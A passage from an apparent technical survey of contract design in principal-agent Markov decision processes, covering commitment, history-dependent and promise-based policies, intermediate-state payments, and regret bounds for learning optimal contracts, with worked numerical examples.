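The gap is in the proof's inductive step, which holds the later contracts fixed without showing that the best policy from step h onwards contains the best policy from step h + 1 onwards. It does in an ordinary MDP, because later decisions affect earlier ones only through the later value, and a higher later value is always better. This argument fails in a PAMDP because the later contracts also affect the earlier incentive constraint through Uₕ₊₁.

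One can confirm this with Wu and colleagues' least-payment equation, which gives the correct payments for any fixed plan. The base example has three states with two actions each, so there are eight plans. The best plan, worth 1.056, takes the costly action at the start and in the success state and the free action in the failure state. The plan from the backward pass is second at 1.0, and none of the other six exceeds 0.656. Wu and colleagues describe V\* as the maximum over all plans before they replace that search with the faster backward pass. The backward pass rejects the best plan at the last step because the free action earns the principal only 0.156 after a failure, while the costly one earns her 0.5.

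The same example is also a counterexample to Wu and colleagues' remark that it makes no difference when the principal announces her contracts. Their reasoning justifies solving the game backwards when she chooses each contract as the game proceeds, but it does not show that she gains nothing by fixing the contracts beforehand. Wu and colleagues posted a second version on 2 July 2024, a day after the first, with the theorem and the remark unchanged.

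Theorem 1 is correct if "optimal" means optimal from every state onwards, as Bollini and colleagues read it. The choice of meaning also matters elsewhere in the paper, because the principal's regret while she learns is measured against V\*.

The principal gains nothing by committing to future payments if she can pay for actions directly, because the agent then has no rent that she could threaten to withhold. Ivanov and colleagues accordingly find that when actions are observed, the subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium.

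### When two paths lead to the same state

In the examples so far, a contract for the failure state applies only to an agent who has failed. But an agent can usually reach the same state in several ways. Suppose that success and failure at the first step lead to separate intermediate states where there is nothing to do, and that both then lead to a common state where the agent faces the second job from the base example.

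A policy is Markovian if each contract depends only on the current state and step. Under a Markovian policy, the agent expects the same utility from the second job whether he succeeded or failed at the first. This utility cancels out of the first incentive constraint, so the first payment returns to 1 and the principal's total to 1.0. Announcing the policy in advance no longer helps her, because refusing to pay in the common state would also penalize an agent who had succeeded, and she would get only 0.656.

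If the principal's payments can depend on how the agent reached the common state, she can offer 1 there after a success and nothing after a failure. This restores the first payment of 0.9 and the total of 1.056. The agent now receives the rent of 0.1 on the second job only if he succeeded earlier, rather than regardless of his earlier result.

Bollini and colleagues prove the general point, their Proposition 3.1, with an example of the same shape. At the start the agent can pay a cost of 1/4 to reach a state worth 1 to the principal, or go free of charge to a state worth nothing. Both lead to a common state, where he has these options:

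- an action that costs 1/2 and always produces an outcome worth 2
- an action that costs 1/8 and produces that outcome half the time
- a free action that earns the principal nothing.

The principal must pay 3/4 for the good outcome to get the best work in the common state. The agent then earns 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 from the first option and 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4 from the second, so he is just willing to take the first. She keeps 5/4. Under a Markovian policy, she must also pay him 1/4 at the start, which leaves her 3/4 from that step and 2 in total. Under a history-dependent policy, she pays nothing at the start. In the common state, she pays 3/4 if he took the costly route and nothing if he took the free one. His rent of 1/4 just covers his initial cost, and her total rises to 9/4.

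That is the whole joint gain. The threat doesn't reduce her payoff in this example because an agent who takes the costly route never ends up on the other route. In the version with chance failures, she carries out the threat against one in ten hard-working agents.

The contracts available to the principal depend on what counts as history. In Bollini and colleagues' model, the history contains the states, her contracts and the actions she recommended, but not the actions the agent took. In Wu and colleagues' PAMDP, she learns the agent's action after each payment. If her later contracts could depend on that action, she could pay nothing for the first job and then, if the agent had worked on it, offer him a flat 0.7 on top of the usual contract for the second. He would get 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 0 in total, the same as by slacking, and she would keep all of the 1.2. Hidden actions would then matter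 only at the last step. The content creators in Wu and colleagues' survey would also have a reason to lie about their hours. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem within an episode because their contract policies are Markovian.

The table collects the principal's totals.

| | Base example | Changed example | Common second job | Bollini and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best contract in every state | 1.000 | 0.806 | 1.000 | 2 |
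| Best Markovian policy announced in advance | 1.056 | 1.074 | 1.000 | 2 |
| Best history-dependent policy | 1.056 | 1.074 | 1.056 | 2.25 |

The policies in the first row are easy to compute by working backwards. Bollini and colleagues prove that those in the middle row are NP-hard even to approximate (their Theorem 3.2). The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every line. They build a PAMDP with a state for each line and each point. The agent can move from a line's state to either of the line's two points at a cost of 1/4, and he may also arrive at any point by chance. Roughly, a rent at one point attracts him from every line that touches it, but a Markovian principal also has to leave that rent to an agent who got there by chance. She therefore wants to leave rents at as few points as possible.

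A principal with a history-dependent policy avoids this conflict because she can treat the two arrivals differently. This helps explain the odd result that the larger class of policies is easier to optimise, at least approximately.

### Replacing the history with a promise

The obstacle to history-dependent policies is their size. A task with five states and ten steps has nearly 10 million possible sequences of states, and the principal might want a different contract after each one. Bollini and colleagues avoid tracking all these sequences by replacing the history with a promise, a single number equal to the utility the principal owes the agent from that point on.

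The idea comes from economics. In 1987 Stephen Spear and Sanjay Srivastava studied moral hazard repeated over an infinite horizon and showed that the agent's promised utility could stand in for everything that had happened before. Bollini and colleagues take their version from more recent work by Martino Bernasconi and colleagues on persuading a far-sighted listener. In that work, a promise is a minimum, and the listener may get much more. Bollini and colleagues need the promise to be exact because the principal cannot see the agent's actions.

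A promise-based policy begins with a promise for each initial state. In state s, with promise ι, the principal looks up a contract p and a recommended action a, or draws them from a short list with given probabilities. Once the next state s′ appears, a fixed rule gives the next promise, g(s′). The past affects what she does only through the current state and promise.

The policy has to meet two conditions. The first is honesty. If the agent follows the recommendation, what he gets now and what she promises him next must add up to what she already owes:

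Σ P(s′ | s, a) [p(s′) + g(s′)] − c(s, a) = ι.

(If she randomises, the left-hand side is an average over her recommendations.) The other condition is a local incentive constraint, which says that no other action a′ would give him more:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) [p(s′) + g(s′)] − c(s, a) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a′) [p(s′) + g(s′)] − c(s, a′).

This is the constraint from the backward pass with the promise g(s′) in place of the continuation value Uₕ₊₁(s′). The principal now chooses g(s′) herself, but she must keep that promise later.

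In the version with a common second job, the principal starts with a promise of 0.1. After a success she pays 0.9 and promises another 0.1, and after a failure she pays and promises nothing. The costly action gives the agent the promised 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1) − 0.8 = 0.1, so the policy is honest. The free action also gives him 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the local constraint holds with equality. In the common state, her offer depends only on the promise. She offers 1 for success if the promise is 0.1 and nothing if it is 0.

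Bollini and colleagues prove that some honest, incentive-compatible policy of this kind always does as well as the best history-dependent policy. To find one approximately, they restrict promises to a grid and fill in a table of the principal's values:

1. Choose a spacing δ. The possible promises are 0, δ, 2δ and so on up to HB, where B is the most she may pay at any step.
2. After the last step, allow only the promise 0 and give it the value 0.
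3. Work backwards through the steps. For each state and each promise on the grid, find the recommendations, contracts and next promises that give her the most, taking her later values from the table and respecting honesty and the local constraint. If she has no way to deliver a promise, mark it as impossible.
4. In each initial state, pick the promise with the highest value.

This backward pass keeps a row of values for the principal in each state, one for each possible promise to the agent, instead of the single value kept by the ordinary pass. For the failure state in the base example, her value is 0.156 at a promise of 0, because she cannot get the costly action without leaving the agent a rent. It rises to 0.5 at a promise of 0.1, then falls to 0.4 at 0.2 because she would be giving money away. The ordinary pass keeps only the 0.5. With the full row, she can choose the entry at 0 instead,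 which is better for her when considered from the first step.

Solving the third step exactly would require a mixed-integer quadratic program, which is generally hard. Bollini and colleagues let the next promises take any value at first and allow the principal to miss the current promise by up to δ, so linear programming can solve the problem. They then round the next promises to the grid. After rounding, the principal may miss a promise by up to 2δ at each step, and these misses add up over the episode.

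### Repairing a policy that is almost incentive compatible

As a result, the policy is only approximately incentive compatible. Bollini and colleagues call a policy ε-incentive compatible if the agent can never gain more than ε by departing from the recommendations. With δ = ε/(4H²), their algorithm finds such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε. The policy is worth at least as much to the principal as the true optimum, provided that the agent follows her recommendations even when he could do slightly better by departing from them.

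Such an assumption can greatly reduce the principal's payoff. Suppose that in the common-state version she pays 0.89 at the start instead of 0.9. She would get 1.065 if the agent took the costly action. But that action is now worth 0.091 to him and the free one 0.099, so he gains 0.008 by taking the free one. If he does, she gets only 0.257.

To prevent this, Bollini and colleagues mix a little of the principal's own reward r into every payment:

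p′(s′) = (1 − √ε) p(s′) + √ε r(s′).

They extend a device that Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen had used for one-step contracts. To see why it works, take any way the agent might behave, and let U and V be his total and hers under the old contracts. Under the new ones his total is U + √ε V, so he now cares slightly about her profit. He may still depart from the recommendations. But they were within ε of the best he could do, so a departure raises U by at most ε. He would accept it only if √ε times the fall in V were no larger than that, which means that V falls by at most √ε. The principal also gives up a share √ε of her profit. Since she can earn at most 1 per step, that share costs her at most H√ε. Her total loss is therefore no more than

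(H + 1)√ε.

In the example with the payment of 0.89, ε is 0.008 and the share is about 9 percent. The repair raises the payment for success at the start to about 0.95, so the agent goes back to the costly action and the principal gets 0.969. She would have got more by restoring the missing 0.01, but she could do that only because the example is small enough to see which payment was wrong. The general repair works without her knowing this, and however the agent breaks ties. Unlike the bound Ivanov and colleagues give for nudging, its bound has no term for how much the outcome probabilities of different actions overlap.

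Finally, the algorithm replaces each recommended action with the one the agent will actually take under the new contracts, then recomputes the promises so that they are accurate again.

Keeping the principal's loss small can require a very large grid. With ten steps and ε = 0.0001, the principal loses at most 11 × 0.01 = 0.11, when the total reward could be as high as 10. The spacing is then 0.0001/400, and with payments capped at 1 the grid has 40 million promises for each state and step. The work grows only polynomially, but that doesn't make the algorithm practical as it stands. The grid is designed for the worst case, and some problems need far fewer promises. In the common-state version, the best policy uses only the promises 0 and 0.1.

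### Private observations and intermediate states

All of this assumes that both parties see every state. Jiarui Gan and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a 2025 NeurIPS paper. In their model, the principal and the agent each observe things the other does not, and the principal commits to a history-dependent policy for acting on the agent's reports and revealing her own information. The general problem is intractable, but they compute near-optimal policies efficiently if the state and the history of play are revealed at the end of each step, which is a strong condition for a problem of hidden actions. In the model of Bollini and colleagues, the state is always public but the principal never learns the agent's actions, so neither result is a special case of the other.

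Zhang and Fang (2026), in *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design*, keep the states public and study what the principal gains from using them. The agent takes a first action, which leads to an intermediate state, and then a final action, which leads to an outcome. The principal values only the outcome. Zhang and Fang compare a standard contract, which pays only for the outcome, with one that also pays for reaching certain intermediate states and another that ends the task if it reaches a bad intermediate state, leaving both parties with nothing.

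In one example, a teacher gets 5 if a student's program works. Early effort costs the student 1.8 and leads to a pass in the mid-term presentation with probability 0.9. Without that effort, the student always fails the presentation. After a pass the program is sure to work, and after a fail it works with probability 0.1 unless the student makes a further costly effort. The best standard contract pays 20/9 for a working program and leaves the teacher about 2.53. Zhang and Fang's alternative pays 2 for a pass and 0.1 for a working program, which leaves her 2.659. If she drops the 0.1 and pays only for a pass, the student is just willing to make the early effort and she keeps 2.75.

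Such payments help because the teacher can learn something about the early effort from the presentation. If the agent has only one possible first action, there is no earlier choice to influence, and Zhang and Fang prove that paying for intermediate states gains nothing. Ending the task can still help, since it lets the principal avoid states where she would lose money. If each outcome can follow from only one intermediate state, the outcome already reveals the state, and neither contract improves on the standard one. Zhang and Fang also construct cases where the first action fully determines the state and either contract earns on the order of N₁N₂ times as much as the best standard contract, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of first and final actions.

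Their example of ending the task early shows how much of the gain depends on commitment. An employer gets 10 for a finished job. Early effort costs the worker 8 and almost always (with probability 0.99) leads to a good state, from which success is certain. Without it the job reaches a bad state, where a further effort costing 4 gives a 0.6 chance of success and no effort gives 0.1. The best standard contract pays 8. The worker skips the early effort, works only in the bad state and leaves the employer 1.2. If she instead pays 8.2 for success and ends the job in the bad state, he makes the early effort and she gets 0.99 × 1.8, or 1.78. (Zhang and Fang give 1.8, which leaves out the small chance of the bad state.)

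A PAMDP allows a separate contract in each state, which covers both of Zhang and Fang's contracts. The principal can add a bonus for an intermediate state to every payment that follows it. If she refuses all payment in a bad state, the agent gets zero, just as if the task had ended, but the principal still gets whatever the free action produces. In the example, the employer could pay about 8.08 for success after the good state and nothing after the bad one, and keep 1.91.

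But once the job is in the bad state, the employer would earn 1.2 by paying 8 for success and only 1.0 by paying nothing. If she cannot commit, the worker expects her to pay, so he can expect a rent of 0.8 if he skips the early effort. Paying him enough to make the early effort worthwhile would leave her only 1.12, so she forgoes it and earns 1.2, no more than under the standard contract. In this example, an employer who cannot commit gains nothing from being able to pay by intermediate state.

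### Holding the principal to her word

Even a subgame-perfect principal needs some commitment, because she pays after seeing the result. A threat also requires her to withhold an offer that she will later want to make. In the base example, if she relents after a failure and offers 1 for success, she gains 0.344 and the agent gains 0.1. An ordinary contract would not stop them, since the parties can normally change it by agreement. She would need a payment rule that neither of them could change, or something to lose by changing it.

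The principal is worse off making a threat the agent does not believe than making no threat. With a first payment of 0.9, an agent who expects her to relent takes the free action. The principal then gets 0.566 instead of 1.0 in the base example, and 0.440 instead of 0.806 in the changed one. Ivanov and colleagues prefer subgame-perfect equilibrium largely because it rules out threats that nobody has reason to believe, and they accept that it can lower the principal's utility.

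The case for commitment is stronger than this suggests when the principal would gain little by relenting. In the changed example, the threat raises her total by 0.268, and relenting would earn her only 0.02, so she would keep to the contract if rewriting it cost her more than that. In the base example, the threat raises her total by only 0.056, and she would gain 0.344 by relenting.

Reputation could also make the principal keep her word. Suppose she deals with many agents in turn, and that if she relents once, no later agent will believe her. Keeping her word lowers her payoff by 0.344 now and raises it by 0.056 with each later agent, so in the base example it is worthwhile if at least seven more are to come. In the changed example, one is enough. This fails if everyone knows which agent is last. That agent has no reason to believe the threat, so neither does the one before him, and so on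 back to the first.

If the agent only partly believes the principal's commitment, she can still get part of the gain by raising the first payment to account for his doubt. If he correctly believes she will relent with probability q, the first payment in the base example must be 0.9 + 0.1q, and her total is 1.056 − 0.056q, which is never below the 1.0 she gets without commitment. But if she overestimates how much he believes her, she will set the first payment too low, and even a slight shortfall leads him to take the free action.

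The promises in Bollini and colleagues' policies raise the opposite worry, that the principal will fail to pay what she owes. She can often avoid this by paying early. If she owes the agent more than he would get from the contract she would offer later anyway, she can pay the excess as soon as he reaches the state, at the same expected cost, unless a cap on payments prevents it. She can't replace a refusal to pay with an immediate penalty, because limited liability stops her from collecting one.

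## Learning the payments when the environment is unknown

So far the principal has known the agent's costs and the transition probabilities. Wu and colleagues also study a principal who must learn them by offering contracts. She faces the task T times, announces a contract policy before each episode and uses the results to improve the next policy. The agent knows both the costs and the probabilities throughout, and he plays his best response to the announced policy. Wu and colleagues consider this assumption realistic for content creators and drivers, who usually know their work better than the platform does.

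### Regret

The usual measure of how well she learns is her regret, which is what she loses in total by not having used the best contract policy from the start:

Reg(T) = Σ (V\* − Vᵗ).

Here V\* is the value of the best policy, Vᵗ is the value of the policy she announces in episode t, and the sum runs over all T episodes. If regret grows more slowly than T, her average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Over a million episodes, regret of √T is 1,000, or 0.001 per episode, and regret of T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 0.01 per episode. These rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and the constants in this subject can be very large.

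With a single step, V\* is the largest value of r(a) − ζ(a), where r(a) is the expected reward from action *a* and ζ(a) is the least expected payment that induces it. Learning r(a) alone is the standard bandit problem, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. The principal also has to learn ζ(a), and offering slightly too little can cost her far more than offering slightly too much. In the one-step example, where the right payment on success is 1, offering 1.01 lowers her profit from 0.5 to 0.491, while offering 0.99 lowers it to 0.057 because the agent takes the free action instead. Her profit jumps at the payment where the agent switches actions, so similar contracts may earn her very different amounts.

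### Paying for the action itself

The learning problem is easiest if the principal can pay for actions directly, because ζ(a) is then just the agent's cost. She can find it by binary search. She starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, offers the midpoint for action *a* and offers nothing for any other action. If the agent takes *a*, his cost is at most the midpoint, which becomes the new upper bound. If he declines, the midpoint becomes the new lower bound. (The proof in Wu and colleagues has these two updates the wrong way round.)

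For an action that costs the agent 0.8, the principal would offer 0.5 and 0.75, which he declines, then 0.875 and 0.8125, which he accepts, and so on. Each offer halves the interval that contains the cost, so after eight offers she knows that the cost lies between 0.797 and 0.801. Eight offers are enough for a tolerance of 0.01 whatever the cost is, because Wu and colleagues require an interval half as wide as the tolerance, or 0.005, and eight halvings leave one about 0.004 wide (2⁻⁸). If there are too many actions to search one by one but d features determine their costs, the number of offers grows with d instead of the number of actions.

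The search is fast because the agent's choice shows without error whether an offer was high enough. Rewards are noisy, so the principal needs four times as many observations to halve the error in an estimate of r(a). Wu and colleagues therefore have her search for the costs first, then run an ordinary bandit algorithm with the prices she has found. Searching to a tolerance of 0.001 takes eleven offers per action and limits the total overpayment over a million rounds to about 1,000. The regret is of order √T, the same as in a bandit problem where the learner can choose the options herself. Scheid and colleagues had studied the same two cases, with separate actions and with features, earlier in 2024.

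All this depends on the agent answering each offer as if he would never return. Suppose the same agent returns every round and declines every offer in the search above. He gives up the 0.093 he would have earned from the four offers that covered his cost, but the principal concludes that his cost is about 1 and pays him that, so he earns 0.2 in every later round. The search can also fail if he makes an honest mistake. If he accidentally accepts the opening offer of 0.5, she never tries a higher price, and he rejects every later offer for that action.

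### Why hidden actions are harder to price

When the principal can pay only for results, the right payment depends on how much more often the good action succeeds than the bad one, so she has to know how often the bad one succeeds. In the example, the right payment is 1 if the free action succeeds with probability 0.1, and 1.14 if it succeeds with probability 0.2. She learns nothing directly about this probability while the agent works hard, and she loses 0.344 each time she lets him slack to find out.

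Wu and colleagues separate the pricing of actions from the choice among them. For each action *a* they define a margin set, which contains the contracts that make *a* better for the agent than any alternative by at least ε:

Σ [P(s | a) − P(s | a′)] x(s) ≥ c(a) − c(a′) + ε for every other action a′.

The margin protects her against the jump in profit. To bound the margin's cost, Wu and colleagues assume that each action has a set of outcomes whose probability is at least λ higher under that action than under any other. Adding ε/λ to the payments for those outcomes then secures the margin. In the example, λ is 0.8, the difference between the two chances of success.

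Once she has the margin sets, each round goes as follows:

1. For every action, she finds the cheapest contract in its margin set, using her current estimates of the outcome probabilities.
2. She adds a bonus to each action's estimated profit. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has taken that action.
3. She picks the action with the highest total and offers its contract.
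4. She sees the action and the outcome, and updates her estimates.

The bonus makes the principal optimistic about actions she has seldom tried, so she doesn't give up on a good one after a few bad results. The margin makes her cautious in setting pay, so that the agent takes the action she wants to test. Theorem 2 of Wu and colleagues bounds the regret at order η√T + Tε/λ, where η is the cap on payments and ε is the margin. A margin of 1/√T makes the second term √T/λ. Over a million rounds, that term is 1,250 if λ is 0.8 and 100,000 if λ is 0.01.

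The condition with λ is stricter than it looks. Suppose the agent has three levels of effort, which succeed with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and cost 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The middle level is easy to induce, since he chooses it whenever success pays between 0.5 and 1.5. But success is most likely under the highest level and failure under the lowest, so no set of outcomes is most likely under the middle one. With two outcomes, at most two actions can meet the condition. In effect, the condition requires actions that a contract could induce whatever they cost. This looks more like a limit of the proof than of the method, since the middle level has a good margin set.

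### Finding the margin sets

How fast the principal learns now depends on how quickly she can find the margin sets. For the case where she knows neither the costs nor the outcome probabilities, Wu and colleagues assume that she starts with a contract for each action that induces the agent to take it, but may pay far more than necessary. She spends T^(2/3) rounds using these contracts to induce each action equally often, which lets her estimate the outcome probabilities to within about T^(−1/3).

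She then works out the differences in cost between actions by taking weighted averages of two starter contracts. Suppose one pays 2 on success and induces the costly action, while the other pays nothing and induces the free one. A binary search between 0 and 2 finds the payment at which the agent switches, which is 1 in the example. At that payment the two actions are equally good for him, so the difference in cost equals the difference in expected payment, (0.9 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.8. If no contract makes him switch directly between two actions, she adds up the cost differences along a chain of actions where he does switch directly from each to the next.

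Finally, she commits to the contract that looks best. Over a million rounds, the preparation takes about 10,000 rounds and leaves an error of about 0.01 per round, so she loses about another 10,000 in the rounds that follow. If she prepared for only 1,000 rounds, the error would be about 0.03 and the later loss about 30,000. The scheme's regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3).

Assuming that the principal has starter contracts is less restrictive than it seems. Wu and colleagues suggest that she ask the agent to list the terms on which he would provide each level of service. He may ask for too much, but the search will bring the price back down if he responds honestly to the contracts it tries. If he asks for too little, she will see that he has taken a different action. Without such a list, she would have to find contracts that induce each action herself. In related games where a leader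 commits to a strategy, the equivalent task can take exponentially many rounds.

If the principal knows the costs, she can avoid the long preparation. She searches for the switching payment as before, but now uses it to solve for the probabilities. If the costs differ by 0.8 and the agent switches at a payment of 1, the chances of success must differ by 0.8. She learns this after the agent has slacked for a few rounds instead of thousands. With more outcomes, she draws random lines through the space of contracts, finds the points where the agent switches, and collects more switching points nearby until she can solve for all the differences in probability. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the precision, so the regret falls to order √T.

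With one step, it isn't clear that the principal needs to know the agent's costs to set the payments. The switching points determine each incentive constraint up to a positive multiple, and that multiple doesn't affect which contracts satisfy the constraint. In the two-outcome example, the payment at which the agent switches actions is the one she needs. Knowing the costs matters more with several steps, because she also has to calculate the agent's continuation values.

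The search for √T also requires that every action be the agent's best choice on at least a share ς of the contracts searched, and that no two actions cost the same. Wu and colleagues treat the dependence on ς as a constant, but their lower bound on the chance that a random line finds a useful boundary shrinks roughly like (ς²/3d)ᵈ, where d is the number of outcomes. With five outcomes and a share of one tenth, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁶. The search may do much better than this, but the bound is too small to be useful for a problem of that size.

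### Learning from outcomes alone

In each of these schemes the principal learns the agent's action after she has paid him. If she had to infer it from repeated outcomes of the same contract instead, the number of repetitions would depend on how much the outcome probabilities differ between actions. If success has probability 0.9 under one action and 0.1 under the other, she can identify the action 97 percent of the time after three repetitions. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.50, she needs about 27,000 repetitions to be right 95 percent of the time.

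Most work on learning contracts without states assumes that the principal never sees the action. Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues began this work with a study of crowdsourcing (journal version 2016). *Learning Optimal Contracts* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) describes that study as limited to problems with a very specific structure. Banghua Zhu and colleagues studied the general problem in 2022. With m outcomes, their algorithm has regret of order √m · T^(1−1/(2m+1)), which is nearly proportional to T when m is large.

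Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, have since found the best possible regret rate for a fixed number of outcomes, m. The principal doesn't know the actions, the costs or the probabilities, and the agent may be a different person every round. Over T rounds, regret grows as T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. This is T^(2/3) with two outcomes and T^(10/11) with ten. Over a million rounds, T^(10/11) is about 285,000, and the principal could earn at most a million.

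Their algorithm avoids the jump in profit by aiming for a target value of the payment plus the chance of success. In the one-step example, this sum stays below 1.1 while the payment is under 1, then jumps to 1.9 when the payment reaches 1. Suppose the principal sets a target of 1.9. After each result, she calculates a total, which is the payment plus 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. She lowers the payment if the total is above the target and raises it if the total is below, in ever smaller steps. On average, the payment rises when it is below 1 and falls when it is above 1, so it settles at 1 even though she doesn't know that the agent starts working there. A target of 1.88 also holds the payment near 1, and the agent still works in about 97 percent of rounds. A small error in the target therefore reduces her profit only slightly, whereas a fixed payment set just below 1 would lose her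 most of it.

The principal doesn't know the right target, so she runs one such process for each point on a grid and gives more rounds to the processes that have earned more. Only the differences between payments affect the agent's choice, so the grid has m − 1 dimensions and grows quickly with the number of outcomes, m. Ai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the resulting rate in the worst case. An organisation that grades performance more finely can write better contracts but may take longer to find a good one.

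Zhu and colleagues had already claimed a lower bound, which Dütting and colleagues and Bacchiocchi and colleagues give as T^(1−1/(m+2)). Ai and colleagues found a gap in its proof for more than two outcomes. The proof slightly lowers the cost of one action and requires the agent to choose that action under certain contracts. But the action's disadvantages add up across the outcomes, while the cost reduction counts only once, so under some of those contracts he would choose a different action. The new rate matches the old bound if m in the old bound excludes the outcome worth nothing, so the bound seems to have been right under that count even though its proof failed.

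In the worst cases behind the lower bound, the number of actions grows with T. If the agent has a fixed number n of actions, Bacchiocchi and colleagues achieve regret of order mⁿT^(4/5). Their principal repeats each contract many times, estimates the outcome probabilities and treats actions with similar probabilities as one. She restarts her map of the contracts whenever she discovers a new kind of behaviour. The exponent of T no longer depends on m, but the factor mⁿ still does. With ten outcomes and three actions, the bound improves on the trivial one only after about 10¹⁵ rounds. Bacchiocchi and colleagues also show that a cap on payments is necessary. Without one, no fixed number of rounds guarantees a nearly optimal contract, because the best contract may need a larger payment than any the principal has tried.

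The principal can do far better when the agent has just two actions. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies a principal who knows the outcome probabilities but not the agent's cost of effort. For any number of outcomes, her regret is of order √T if this cost stays fixed and T^(2/3) if it changes from round to round in the worst possible way. For a fixed cost, she uses a binary search that allows for noisy outcomes, then adds a safety margin. Other kinds of structure have helped less. Poiani and colleagues report a rate of T^(20/21) from Chen and colleagues, who assume that more effort improves results with diminishing returns.

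| | What the principal knows or sees | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, paying for actions | The action, before paying | T^(1/2) |
| Wu and colleagues, hidden actions | The action, after paying; a starter contract for each | T^(2/3) |
| Wu and colleagues, hidden actions, known costs | The action, after paying; all costs | T^(1/2) |
| Bacchiocchi and colleagues, n actions | Outcomes only | mⁿT^(4/5) |
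| Ai and colleagues, any number of actions | Outcomes only | T^(m/(m+1)) |
| Poiani and colleagues, two actions, changing cost | Outcomes; their probabilities | T^(2/3) |
| Poiani and colleagues, two actions, fixed cost | Outcomes; their probabilities | T^(1/2) |

With two outcomes, Ai and colleagues match the T^(2/3) rate of Wu and colleagues without assuming starter contracts or the condition with λ, and without observing the agent's action. With more outcomes, the assumptions of Wu and colleagues give a better exponent.

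Every rate in the table is for the principal's regret against the best single contract under the cap on payments. Zhu and colleagues also obtained T^(2/3) for linear contracts with any number of outcomes, but only against the best linear contract. In the three-action example at the beginning, a principal who always used the best linear contract would still earn 0.5 less per round than with the best contract overall.

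### Probing one step at a time

A task with several steps fits the same scheme if one treats each complete plan as a single action, and Wu and colleagues note that this already gives T^(2/3). But even the small problem with 14 million plans has far too many to try. They therefore assume that the principal knows the agent's costs, and have her learn how the actions' transition probabilities differ in each state.

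To study a state at step h, the principal varies the contract there and keeps all later contracts fixed. The agent's continuation values then stay the same, so if he switches actions, the changed payment must be the cause. If she also changed the later contracts, the payment at which he switches would shift with his continuation values, and she couldn't interpret it.

The principal also has to get the agent to the state, which she does by adding the same large bonus to every payment that follows it and paying nothing elsewhere. The agent tries to reach the state to collect the bonus. Once there, he gets it whatever he does, so it doesn't affect the choice she wants to observe. In the small two-step example, a bonus of about 3.6 after the success state makes him work hard at the start, while the same bonus after the failure state instead makes him slack.

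The bonus can be very large. If some plan reaches every state with probability at least 2κ₀, Wu and colleagues set the bonus at H/κ₀ times the highest cost. With ten steps, costs of up to 1 and κ₀ = 0.01, the bonus is 1,000, and the cap on payments has to be at least that high. The principal then pays at least 10 per episode on average while she searches, which is as much as the whole task could earn her. The number of search episodes grows with HAS⁵/κ₀, which is over 9 million with five states and three actions, before logarithms and further constants. Neither the size of the payments nor this factor appears in the rate, because the search needs only on the order of log T episodes.

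After the search, the principal can use each visit to a state to learn about every action there. If she sees where one action leads and knows how its probabilities differ from another's, she can correct for the difference and count the visit towards both. The accuracy of her payments then depends on how often the agent visits the state, not on how often he takes each action.

To ensure enough visits, Wu and colleagues assume that every action in every state leads to every other state with probability at least κ. This assumption rules out any task with stages that cannot recur or mistakes that cannot be undone, including the two-step example, where the agent never returns to the start. They expect future work to relax it.

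### Two solvers and two benchmarks

Theorem 3 gives regret of order √T for two ways of computing the contracts from these estimates. One solver considers every plan. For each, it finds the cheapest contracts that make the plan better for the agent than any other plan by a small margin, and then picks the plan with the highest optimistic profit. Its regret is of order

(S√A + 1/√κ) H² √T.

(The theorem has A^(−1/2) instead of √A, but the lemma behind it gives √A, and regret is unlikely to fall as the agent gains more actions.) The bound grows modestly with the horizon, but the computation is infeasible even for small problems. With 14 million plans, the solver needs 14 million linear programs, each comparing one plan with all the others.

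The other solver runs the backward pass with a margin and a bonus at every step. It needs only 45 linear programs in the same problem. Its regret is of order

(H²S√A + ηλ^(1−H)/√κ) √T,

where λ is now the smallest advantage in any state at any step. The exponential term arises because errors build up from the last step to the first. If the principal is unsure by α how much the agent values the next state, she may have to add up to α/λ to the payment to be safe. His value in the current state becomes uncertain by about that much, and the step before has to allow for it.

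| | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8 | 7.5 | 56,000 |
| λ = 0.5 | 512 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| λ = 0.1 | 10⁹ | 10⁴⁹ |

The table gives the factor λ^(1−H). With ten steps and λ = 0.5, this factor alone means she needs about 26 million episodes before the bound on her average loss drops to 0.1. With λ = 0.1, she needs 10²⁰ episodes. These figures are for η = κ = 1, but the steering bonus may already require an η of 1,000. Wu and colleagues give no matching lower bound, so the growth may come from their analysis rather than the problem.

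The two solvers also approach different values, although the theorem measures both against V\*. The solver that compares whole plans approaches the value of the best Markovian policy the principal could announce in advance. The solver that works backwards approaches the subgame-perfect value, which can be lower. In a problem like the base example, its regret against V\* would keep growing by about 0.056 per episode, so its √T bound can hold only if V\* means the subgame-perfect value.

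Wu and colleagues leave open whether a single solver could both run fast and avoid the exponential term. This seems possible for the subgame-perfect benchmark but less likely for the best policy announced in advance, because a principal who knew the environment could simulate the agent and run the learning algorithm on the simulation. A fast algorithm with low regret would then find a nearly optimal Markovian policy, a problem that Bollini and colleagues proved NP-hard in general. The extra conditions in Theorem 3 might exclude the hard cases, though.

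## Training principal and agent with deep reinforcement learning

The methods so far calculate a contract for each state, so they only work if there are few enough states to go through one by one. For larger tasks, Ivanov and colleagues train neural networks to estimate both players' values from sampled experience. Like the backward pass, their method looks for the subgame-perfect contracts. It has no regret bound for the period when the principal is learning.

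### Optimising the two policies in turn

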